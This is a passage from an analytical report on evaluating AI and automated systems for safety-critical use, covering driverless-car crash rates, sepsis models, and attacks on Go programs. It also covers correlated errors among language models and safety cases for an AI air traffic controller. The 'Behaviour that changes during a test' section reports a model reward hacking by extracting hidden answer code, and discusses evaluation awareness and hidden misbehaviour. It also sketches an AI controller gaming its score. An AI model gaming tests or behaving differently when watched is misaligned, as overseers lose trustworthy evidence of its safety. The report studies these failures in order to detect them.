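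Waymo's estimated safety advantage in San Francisco depends on which human crash rate is used. Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. This is more than five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues calculated for the wider urban area without correcting for unreported crashes or for where Waymo drives. Waymo also counts more of its own crashes as injury crashes, with 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco compared with 0.31 in their study. Waymo's injury crash rate is 90% below the human rate in its own comparison and 76% below it in theirs. Even Waymo's higher figure for itself is 47% below Teoh and colleagues' lower figure for people, although that comparison is biased against Waymo. There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo has a lower injury crash rate than human drivers, but the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

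### Insurance claims as a second measure

Insurance claims depend less on police reporting. A claim against a driver's liability insurance normally succeeds only if the driver was responsible, so claims are also a rough measure of fault. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, led two studies in collaboration with Waymo. Three of the first study's six authors also wrote papers for Waymo.

The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found that driverless cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers, and no injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives its results.

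| Human-driven cars used for comparison | Property-damage claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All cars | Waymo had 88% fewer | Waymo had 92% fewer |
| Cars from model years 2018 to 2021 | Waymo had 86% fewer | Waymo had 90% fewer |

The second row compares Waymo with drivers of newer cars, since Waymo's own cars are newer than most. Judging by the percentages, these drivers had roughly 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than all drivers. Waymo's advantage is far larger, so modern brakes and warning systems explain little of it.

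The human crash rates are less precise than they look. Swiss Re grouped claims by the postal area where the policyholder lived, although people often crash elsewhere. The first study also did not separate freeways from streets, and the second study covers less than a tenth of the miles Waymo has now driven. But the claims studies and the police-report studies have different weaknesses, and both find a large advantage for driverless cars.

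### Deaths and minor crashes

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but human drivers with that crash rate would have had a 33% chance of also having none over the same distance.

Human drivers at that rate would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo counted only three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so it counted at most three fatal ones. Drivers at the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance 15% of the time, and one or none only 1.7% of the time. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on whether one or two crashes were fatal. Waymo's count of three also excludes any crash for which it has not obtained the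 police report.

Such small numbers are hard to interpret. In September 2025, for example, a motorcyclist died after he ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off. Federal records list this as a fatal crash involving Waymo, though by this account the Waymo car did not strike him.

The 95% reduction in serious crashes probably means fewer deaths. Waymo's cars don't speed or drink, which removes common causes of fatal crashes. Its researchers also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But simulations of human drivers' crashes cannot include those that only a driverless car would cause. Waymo's researchers have calculated fatal crash rates for the 50 largest American urban areas to prepare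 for a direct comparison, in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues).

Minor crashes are plentiful, but nobody knows well how often human drivers have them, because many go unreported. Waymo's page gives the unreported share of property-damage crashes as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. Correcting for unreported crashes would multiply the police count by 2.5 using the first figure and by 3.3 using the second, so the second gives a human crash rate about a third higher than the first.

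### Tesla's figures and other companies

Tesla has for years published crash rates for cars using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, alongside rates for cars without it. These rates are hard to compare, mainly because Autopilot is used more on freeways, where crashes are rarer. Suppose drivers crash once per million miles on freeways and three times per million on other streets, with or without Autopilot. If 90% of Autopilot miles are on freeways, the rate with Autopilot is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 crashes per million miles. If only half of the other miles are on freeways, the rate without it is 2. Autopilot then appears to reduce crashes by 40% even though it makes no difference.

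*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* found that a claimed 43% reduction in crashes with Tesla's Autopilot shrank to 10% after a correction for freeway driving. Correcting for drivers' ages would have raised the reported crash rates by another 11%. The rates could not be compared with those of the general public because Tesla had not made clear how severe a crash had to be to count. A human also supervises Autopilot and can take over, so the figures describe the driver and software together.

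Tesla's driverless taxis had covered only 380,000 miles without supervision by July 2026, according to Electrek. At Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers in Austin, people would be expected to have about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, with a 29% chance of having none. Even a record with no injury crashes would therefore be little evidence that the taxis are safer than human drivers.

Most operators of driverless cars do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead. This can show whether a company has an unusually large share of one kind of crash, but not whether it has a higher crash rate overall.

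Waymo's crash record does not show how safe other companies' driverless cars are. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared Waymo's and Cruise's early driverless operations in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers, while Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had a significantly higher one.

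### School buses

A crash record also leaves out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin reported about 20 such violations during the school year. In December, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars, but the district said violations had continued after an update intended to stop them.

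None of these violations added to Waymo's crash figures. People also drive past stopped buses illegally, so a comparison would need to count how many stopped buses each group encountered and how many it passed. Cameras on school buses could supply both numbers. Even if Waymo's cars pass stopped buses less often than people do, they have still broken a simple rule repeatedly in a situation the company knew about.

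### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Teoh and colleagues report that the child was 9 and had minor injuries. Waymo said that the child ran into the road from behind a tall parked vehicle, and that its car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

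Waymo uses such a model because it lacks the mileage figures needed to calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers. The company said in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that it wanted to compare its cars with a "nominal safe driver" and not only with drivers at their worst. It now describes the modelled driver as "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". The model estimates when this driver would notice the danger, how long they would take to respond and how hard they would brake.

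A short calculation shows how sensitive the result is. For a car that brakes steadily,

(impact speed)² = (starting speed)² − 2 × braking rate × braking distance

If both drivers start at 17 mph and brake at 0.8 g, a hard stop on a dry road, Waymo's car must have braked for about 10.6 feet to slow to 6 mph, and the modelled driver for 3.9 feet to slow to 14 mph. At 17 mph, a car covers the 6.7-foot difference in 0.27 seconds. Braking about a quarter of a second later could therefore explain the person's whole difference in impact speed. That delay is plausible for an attentive person compared with a computer, but an error of a tenth of a second in the model would change the human impact speed by 2 mph or more.

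The speed before the child appeared matters even more. Attentive drivers may slow down when they see a school and parked vehicles that could hide a child. With the same delay and braking, a person who had approached at 12 mph would have hit the child at about 2 mph, more slowly than Waymo's car did. A model that starts both drivers at the same speed compares their reactions but leaves out this caution.

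To check Waymo's claim, outside researchers would need the car's recordings, including its speed and position when the child first became visible. They would also need the model's settings and a range of human response times, because attentive people react at different speeds. They could test ordinary drivers on the same scene in a simulator, without warning them about the child, and record their approach speed and braking. The NTSB has opened an investigation into the collision and could obtain some of this evidence. Waymo would also have to apply the model to all its serious conflicts, because a company that publishes only the favourable results can make its cars look better than attentive people.

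### Whether a better average is enough

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a lower average crash rate is necessary but not enough to make a car acceptably safe. He objects to a car that shifts risk from one group to another, especially to people who never chose to use it. He also thinks a driverless car should meet the duties of a careful human driver on every trip. A court would not excuse a driver for passing a stopped school bus just because she had gone years without a crash.

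Driverless cars could reduce total injuries while injuring more pedestrians. In a hypothetical year, human drivers injure 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians, while driverless cars covering the same miles injure 20 people in cars and 30 pedestrians. Total injuries fall by half, but pedestrian injuries rise by 50%, and pedestrians get none of the benefit of riding in the cars.

Waymo's figures do not show this pattern for the main groups outside its cars.

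| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, had also found no significant increase in any of 11 crash types over 56.7 million miles. Teoh and colleagues found 19% more cyclist crashes than for human drivers, but this estimate is based on three crashes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 62% fewer to 3.7 times as many. The evidence therefore answers Koopman's worry about pedestrians and cyclists in general, but not about children getting off school buses, who are too few to affect the total for pedestrians.

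Supporters of faster adoption reply that delay also leads to deaths. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, complained in a statement that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting more than 36,000 road deaths a year. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which modelled the choice between introducing cars that are slightly safer than human drivers and waiting years for much safer ones. In the model, introducing the slightly safer cars earlier prevented more harm.

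Waymo estimated in its safety update that its fleet, then driving more than 4 million miles a week, was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, stopping the whole fleet for four weeks would lead to three or four more such crashes, provided that average human drivers took over the same miles. A regulator deciding whether to stop the service because of a fault should weigh those injuries against the ones the fault might cause.

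But an early failure can also delay adoption. Teoh and colleagues point out that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and end two companies' programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. An estimate of the lives saved by early adoption has to include the chance of such a setback.

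Koopman's argument is also compatible with keeping most of the cars on the road. After the school-bus violations, a regulator could have ordered Waymo to avoid streets with school-bus stops when children were travelling, and let it drive elsewhere while it corrected the fault. This would have preserved most of the safety benefit. Stopping every car would be easier to justify if nobody could tell where or when the dangerous behaviour might occur, which is more likely when the system is opaque.

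## Finding failures that an average error rate hides

An average error rate predicts future errors only if future cases resemble the cases used to measure it. It also doesn't show whether errors will come one at a time or all at once.

Suppose *u* is the share of real conflicts between aircraft that differ from anything in an AI air traffic controller's tests. Its error rate in service is:

(1 − *u*) × rate on familiar conflicts + *u* × rate on unfamiliar conflicts

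If the AI loses separation in 0.1 of every 1,000 familiar conflicts and 200 of every 1,000 unfamiliar ones, and 1% of real conflicts are unfamiliar, its rate in service is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 200 = 2.1 per 1,000, which is worse than the human rate of 1.5 used in earlier examples. A test with a million familiar conflicts would put the AI's rate very close to 0.1. Increasing the number to ten million would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 2.1, because the test would still include no unfamiliar conflicts.

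### Hospitals unlike the ones in the test

Distribution shift has repeatedly caused problems for programs that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes hospital-records software, released one in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers then tested it on other hospitals' patients, most prominently in 2021. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to a patient without it, a figure known as the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in these tests, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

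One likely cause was that the model used antibiotics as a clue. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could score well without adding much to what she knew. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the model also applied the same fixed weights at every hospital. Epic's second version, released in 2022, can learn from each hospital's records.

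*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions of the model on the same 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To compare them fairly, the researchers set each version's alarm threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases.

| Range across the four health systems | Original model | Second version |
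|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version did better everywhere, but it still varied between hospitals. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The model therefore caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases.

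A hospital can check for this kind of shift with a shadow trial on its own patients, and an aviation authority could require one in each new sector. A published warning does not always lead users to replace a program. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

Testing locally is less useful when the local data contain the same misleading clue. The Covid-19 programs that DeGrave and colleagues examined in 2021 relied on features such as text printed on chest X-rays. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes a similar problem with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat many of these patients by inserting a chest drain, so a program can learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease. When the researchers removed images with drains from two large collections of X-rays, performance dropped.

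Suppose 80% of X-rays showing a collapsed lung also show a chest drain, which is used to treat it, and a program detects 95% of those cases but only 50% of the others. Its overall detection rate is 86%, but it misses half of the untreated patients. Testers can discover this by reporting results separately for X-rays with and without drains, but only if they think to check for drains.

Radar recordings could mislead an AI controller in the same way. Aircraft in conflict often turn because a controller has told them to, so a program trained to spot conflicts might learn that turning aircraft are in danger. It would do well on recordings but give no warning before the controller acted. A fair test would stop each recording before the controller's first instruction.

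### Weaknesses that an opponent can find

Someone who benefits from a system's mistakes can deliberately create the situations in which it makes them. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go, where programs have been stronger than the best human players for years.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained opponents against a fixed copy of KataGo, so the opponents learned to exploit it rather than to play Go well. Their best opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined about 10 million possibilities before each move.

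The same opponents lost to human amateurs. They beat KataGo by leading it into serious blunders, chiefly misjudging whether a large group of its stones was safe. Human experts could learn the strategy and use it against several other superhuman programs without a computer's help. Keeping a program secret would therefore offer limited protection, since an attacker could practise on a similar one.

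KataGo's strength against ordinary players did little to reveal this weakness. In the formula above, *u* was tiny in normal games, but an opponent who knew about the weakness could raise *u* almost to 1.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences.

| Defence | Against the opponents it prepared for | Against newly trained opponents |
|---|---|---|
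| Practise on positions that show the known weakness | KataGo never lost to the original opponent | Lost up to 92% of games |
| Train attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds | Lost a few percent of games | Lost up to 90% of games |
| Replace the type of neural network | – | Still lost to the same kind of attack |

The new opponents took little computing to train. The one that won 92% of games needed 8% as much as the defence it beat. Extra thinking time helped KataGo but did not make it safe. After the nine rounds of training, the final attacker still won 42% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 possibilities per move. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original one, which amateurs can easily learn to avoid.

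Some people could gain by manipulating an AI air traffic controller, even though it has no opponent in the ordinary sense. An airline might discover that the AI gives shorter routes to aircraft that make requests in a certain order. The airline could also exploit this pattern without anyone intending it, if its planning software kept whichever flight plans led to the shortest delays.

Random testing is a poor way to find rare weaknesses. If a dangerous arrangement of traffic occurs once in 10 million conflicts, a test of 100,000 conflicts has only a 1% chance of including it. A search program could instead start with ordinary simulated traffic, make small changes, and keep those that bring aircraft closer together.

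This kind of search doesn't produce an error rate, because it doesn't measure how often the arrangement occurs in real traffic. But testers could give the same traffic to licensed human controllers in a simulator. If the controllers also lost separation, the AI's failure would count less against it. This comparison fits one of Tseng and colleagues' definitions of robustness, which is that nobody can make the program commit a losing blunder that a human would not commit.

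If a search finds nothing, the authority needs to know how much effort went into it. The authority should also require a new search after each repair. After training on the known weakness, KataGo never lost to the original opponent, so retesting with only that opponent would have made the problem look solved.

### One flight plan that stopped two systems

In a common-mode failure, several units fail at once from one shared cause. On 28 August 2023, a failure of this kind stopped the automatic processing of flight plans for British airspace. The Civil Aviation Authority, Britain's aviation regulator, commissioned the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which traced the failure to a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

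The flight plan complied with international rules. To work out where the aircraft would leave British airspace, the software chose a waypoint coded DVL, for Deauville in France, because that code appeared in the airline's original plan. But the airline's plan used DVL to mean Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the aircraft seemed to leave Britain before it arrived. The software treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself to protect controllers from false information. A backup took over, processed the same plan and also disconnected itself. Both systems had stopped within about 20 seconds of receiving the plan.

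The main system and its backup had separate power supplies, data feeds and rooms, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. This protected NATS against broken equipment but not against a programming mistake. NATS had asked the manufacturer to allow for duplicate codes, but its programmers left out the necessary logic and neither company's testing caught the omission. The manufacturer later agreed that its design should have prevented the backup from receiving a flight plan that had stopped the main system.

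The software had processed more than 15 million plans successfully. By the zero-failure formula, this gives an upper confidence bound of 1 failure in 5 million plans. For a software fault, the risk of losing both systems was the same as the risk of losing one. Squaring the bound, as if the systems failed independently, would have wrongly put the risk of losing both at no more than 1 in 25 trillion.

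Staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, while the software processed around 800 an hour in a busy period. NATS had to restrict flights, which affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, but nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. An AI controller that shut down in this way could be more dangerous, because aircraft already in the air would still need instructions. Human controllers would have to take over immediately, perhaps after years with little practice.

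### Five hundred sectors with the same AI

If 500 copies of one AI each control a sector, and each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error during a shift, the average is 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05 errors per shift, whether the copies fail independently or all together. Three shifts a day is 1,095 shifts a year.

| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per shift | 0.05 | 0.05 |
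| Average errors per year | 55 | 55 |
| Chance of any error in a shift | 4.9% | 0.01% |
| Chance of 500 errors in a shift | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of a year with no errors | Practically none | 90% |

If the errors are independent, one of the 500 sectors has a serious error about once a week, and neighbouring sectors and supervisors can help. If the errors are fully shared, all 500 sectors fail in the same shift about once every nine years on average, with no working sector to help them.

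The shared system would also look better in a one-year trial. It would probably make no errors, while the system with independent errors would make about 55. An authority that compared only these error counts would choose the shared system, even though it can fail everywhere at once.

Counting each sector separately makes this mistake worse. With 500 sectors and 1,095 shifts each, a year contains 547,500 sector shifts. If these were independent, a year without errors would give an upper bound of 1 error in 182,500 sector shifts. But for a fault that affects every sector, the year contains only 1,095 trials, and the bound is 1 in 365 no matter how many sectors are included.

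Real errors would fall between these extremes. An unusual arrangement of aircraft in one sector would not affect the other 499, but a faulty update or corrupted weather data could affect all 500. The authority should therefore list everything the sectors share, make each item fail in a simulator, and count how many sectors stop working properly. It could also keep a different system in some sectors, but this would help only if the two systems made different mistakes.

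### Whether different systems make different mistakes

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified missile-defence problem. They worked from the same specification and could not discuss the problem with each other. The researchers then ran a million random tests on every program.

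The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. Some students had made the same geometry mistakes, such as overlooking one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Every shared fault the researchers analysed appeared in programs from both universities, so these faults did not come from one teacher or course.

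Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. Models from several companies produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs failed at the same geometric task. Many drew a circle through three points when they should have found the smallest circle that contained them.

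The researchers also combined the programs in groups of three and let the majority decide.

| Failures per million tests | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 387 | 131 |
| Worst | 10,469 | 419 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |

Voting helped, but much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program. The other 47 averaged 173 failures each. If all the programs had failed independently, an average group of three would have failed less than once in a million tests. Voting can correct a mistake only when a majority of the group avoids it.

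Language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions that each had three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

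Later studies measured the correlation between errors on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always occurring together). *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found a correlation close to 1 between errors in repeated answers from one model, and a substantial correlation between errors from different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found correlations of 0.91 within one model and 0.59 between models.

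*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) includes a comparison with people. The forecasting errors of three leading companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent opinions a group is worth, where *N* is the number of members and *ρ* is their average correlation:

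*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

Three AI forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1. A group of human experts could therefore catch more of each other's mistakes than a group of AI systems, even if each AI system was more accurate than each expert.

The average correlation between pairs of systems can also understate the risk that every system fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 of the most advanced models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. That is 30 times the 0.11% predicted by a standard statistical model based on the average correlation. Mistakes in the official answers could explain some of the difference.

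A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the majority often gave the same wrong one. Relying on the best model instead would require knowing beforehand which one it was.

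A weaker but different system may give a more independent check. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied language models that judge the quality of other models' answers. Errors correlated at 0.42 between advanced models from different companies, compared with 0.07 between an advanced model and a less accurate, openly released one. The group with more independent errors did not always have the most accurate majority vote, because weaker models also make more mistakes.

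These results weaken Ross's suggestion that agreement between several AI systems could help certify them. None of the studies involved air traffic control, so an authority would have to measure the correlation itself by giving the same simulated conflicts to each system. It should record how often each pair of systems fails together and how often all of them do.

### Behaviour that changes during a test

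Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with this ability could behave better in tests than in normal use.

A model can also get a good score without doing the task. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR tries to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. But GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

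| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in each case. METR does not consider any of them robust. More tasks could narrow each interval but could not determine how to count the cheating, which depends on whether the same behaviour would be useful outside the test.

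An AI controller could get a similarly misleading score. Suppose testers count only losses of separation inside its sector. The AI could learn to hand over aircraft on course for a conflict early, so that any loss happens in the next sector. It would have a perfect score while making the neighbouring controllers' work more dangerous. Testers would have to decide in advance that such a handover counts as a failure, and watch enough runs to notice it.

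METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was considerably aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR mainly tested what the model could do, and did not measure how much its behavior changed when it thought nobody was testing it. Evaluation awareness is therefore a reasonable concern, but these results do not show how much it changes an error rate.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was easy to see and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR said it might become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to hide its behaviour. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to do so. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR said the review had not changed its conclusions.

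Invented figures show how evaluation awareness could affect a comparison with people. Suppose an AI controller recognises 95% of simulated conflicts as tests and handles all of those correctly. In the remaining 5%, and in all real traffic, it loses separation in 20 of every 1,000 conflicts. Its rate in the simulator is 0.05 × 20 = 1 per 1,000, below the human rate of 1.5. Its rate in real traffic is 20 per 1,000, about 13 times the human rate.

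If the AI recognised every test, a longer test would provide no evidence about its behaviour in service, because a bad system would pass however many conflicts it had to handle. Somebody who was 90% confident in the system before the test should still be 90% confident after it handles a million conflicts without an error.

A system can perform better in tests than in live use without understanding what a test is. Simulated radar tracks may be smoother than real ones, and a neural network may have learned to give good clearances only for smooth tracks. Shadow trials use real tracks, but a system could still distinguish them from live use because the aircraft never follow its clearances.

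Testers can look for such effects by showing the AI the same traffic twice, once with the signs of a simulation and once without. If its clearances matched in all of 1,000 independent pairs, the upper bound on how often they differ would be 0.3%. This result would cover only the signs the testers had thought to change.

### Looking inside the system

The checks described so far depend on testers guessing what might go wrong. Inspecting a system can suggest where to look and sometimes reveal a problem that its test scores gave no reason to suspect.

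Finding a failure helps most with ordinary software, where people can read the code and correct it. Ron and colleagues read the faulty programs and found the mistake about circles, so anyone can work out which other inputs will cause a failure. After the flight-planning failure of August 2023, NATS added a filter to stop the same combination of waypoints from causing another. KataGo's developers knew what kind of position their program misplayed, but they had no line of code to correct. They could only train it on more examples, and new variations of the attack still worked.

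Partial inspection of neural networks has still been useful. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) reports that researchers exposed shortcuts in Covid-19 programs with methods that show which parts of an image influence the result and with networks that generate altered images.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which provides another source of evidence. OpenAI gave METR access to the original reasoning text for GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader can find passages in which a model considers whether it is being tested, which a pass-or-fail score would not show. But this text can be inaccurate, like any stated reason. It could also become less informative if a company trained a model to avoid suspicious passages, since the model might keep the behaviour and stop writing about it. METR therefore counted it in OpenAI's favour that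 the company did not train against the reasoning text.

Most AI controllers would not write out any reasoning, so testers would have to examine the numbers inside the network. They could record these numbers during simulated and live traffic, then train a small program, called a probe, to tell from the numbers which kind of traffic it was. If the probe succeeds, the network contains information about whether the traffic is simulated, but it may not use that information. To find out whether it does, testers could change the relevant numbers during a run and see whether the clearances change.

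Such methods also need testing, since Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps could be misleading. One way to measure a method's reliability is to train networks with known flaws, such as ignoring student pilots, and ask inspectors who do not know about the flaws to use the method to find them.

Suppose inspectors find 80% of these planted flaws, and the authority thinks there is a 30% chance that a new AI controller has a similar flaw. If they inspect it and find nothing, the remaining chance is:

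0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 7.9%

This is a large improvement, and unlike a longer test, inspection could find a flaw that appears only in service. But the 80% comes from flaws that people designed. If inspectors could find only 20% of the flaws that arise naturally in training, the chance of a flaw would still be 26% after the inspection, and the authority would have learned very little from it.

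## Deciding on approval and monitoring the system in use

Inspecting an AI controller can lower the chance of a hidden flaw but cannot rule one out, and a long trial without errors also leaves some doubt. An authority therefore has to combine several kinds of incomplete evidence. Aviation regulators do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

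### What goes into a safety case

Engineers have used such arguments for decades, and Britain's Civil Aviation Authority recommends them, as Keane and colleagues note. The maker states one overall claim and the context in which it should hold, then splits the claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and lists its assumptions so that others can challenge them. For an AI controller, the overall claim might be that it can handle one named sector between midnight and 5 a.m., with no more than eight aircraft at a time, at least as safely as the present team.

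Some parts of the argument still work when nobody can follow the AI's reasoning.

| Part of the argument | Typical evidence | Effect of opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Operating record | Losses of separation per 1,000 conflicts | None, but the record covers only traffic like the traffic in it |
| Design | A link from each safety requirement to the code that meets it | The links break, though the maker can still document its training data, rewards and tests |
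| Failure analysis | A list of the ways each part can fail | Engineers can list failures of the data feed and hardware, but not of the network's judgement |
| Limits of use | Approved sector, traffic, weather and software version | The limits still work, but the maker may not know which conditions matter to the AI |
| Independent safeguards | Tests of conflict alarms, a separate checking program and TCAS | None, if the safeguards share nothing important with the AI |

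The FAA explained the problem with design evidence in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024. For ordinary software, a designer breaks each requirement for the aircraft into requirements for its parts, and can explain how each part meets them. A neural network may contain thousands of learned numbers that nobody can trace back to a requirement. The FAA says engineers may also be unable to identify how such a network could misbehave, and suggests extensive stress testing to make up for this.

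The surviving parts have to support each other. In the invented region used earlier, controllers handle 48,000 conflicts in 500,000 flight hours a year. An AI that loses separation in 1.5 of every 1,000 conflicts would lose it 72 times a year. Eurocontrol's maximum of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour would allow this region 0.0078 accidents a year, so at most about 1 in 9,300 losses of separation could end in a collision.

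A trial can support the figure of 1.5, but the figure of 1 in 9,300 has to be supported by evidence about everything else that keeps aircraft apart. Suppose that 1 in 50 losses would end in a collision if nobody reacted, that a conflict alarm lets people prevent nine in ten of these collisions, and that TCAS prevents 19 in 20 of the rest. Then 1 in 10,000 losses ends in a collision (50 × 10 × 20), which is just within the limit. But if the alarm uses the same faulty data as the AI and fails whenever the AI does, 1 in 1,000 losses ends in a collision. The maker therefore has to show that no common-mode failure could disable both the AI and its safeguards.

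A simple program that blocks dangerous clearances would be a further safeguard. The FAA wants research on a similar approach for aircraft, and asks why the simpler system would be only a backup if it can guarantee safety. In air traffic control, the reason is probably efficiency. A simple program could keep aircraft apart by refusing every climb through another aircraft's level, but flights would burn more fuel and some would never reach their planned altitude.

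### ACAS X as a precedent

Regulators have already accepted one safety system whose decisions nobody wrote by hand, the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X. Its airliner version, ACAS Xa, tells pilots to climb or descend, as TCAS does. Only ACAS Xu, a version for remotely piloted aircraft, also gives instructions to turn.

TCAS uses a large collection of rules written by engineers. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how ACAS X replaces them with a table of numbers. The developers divide possible situations into as many as 10 million states, each combining the positions and speeds of the aircraft. They also assign penalties to bad outcomes, with a very large one for a near collision and smaller ones for alerting the pilots, reversing an instruction or demanding a faster climb.

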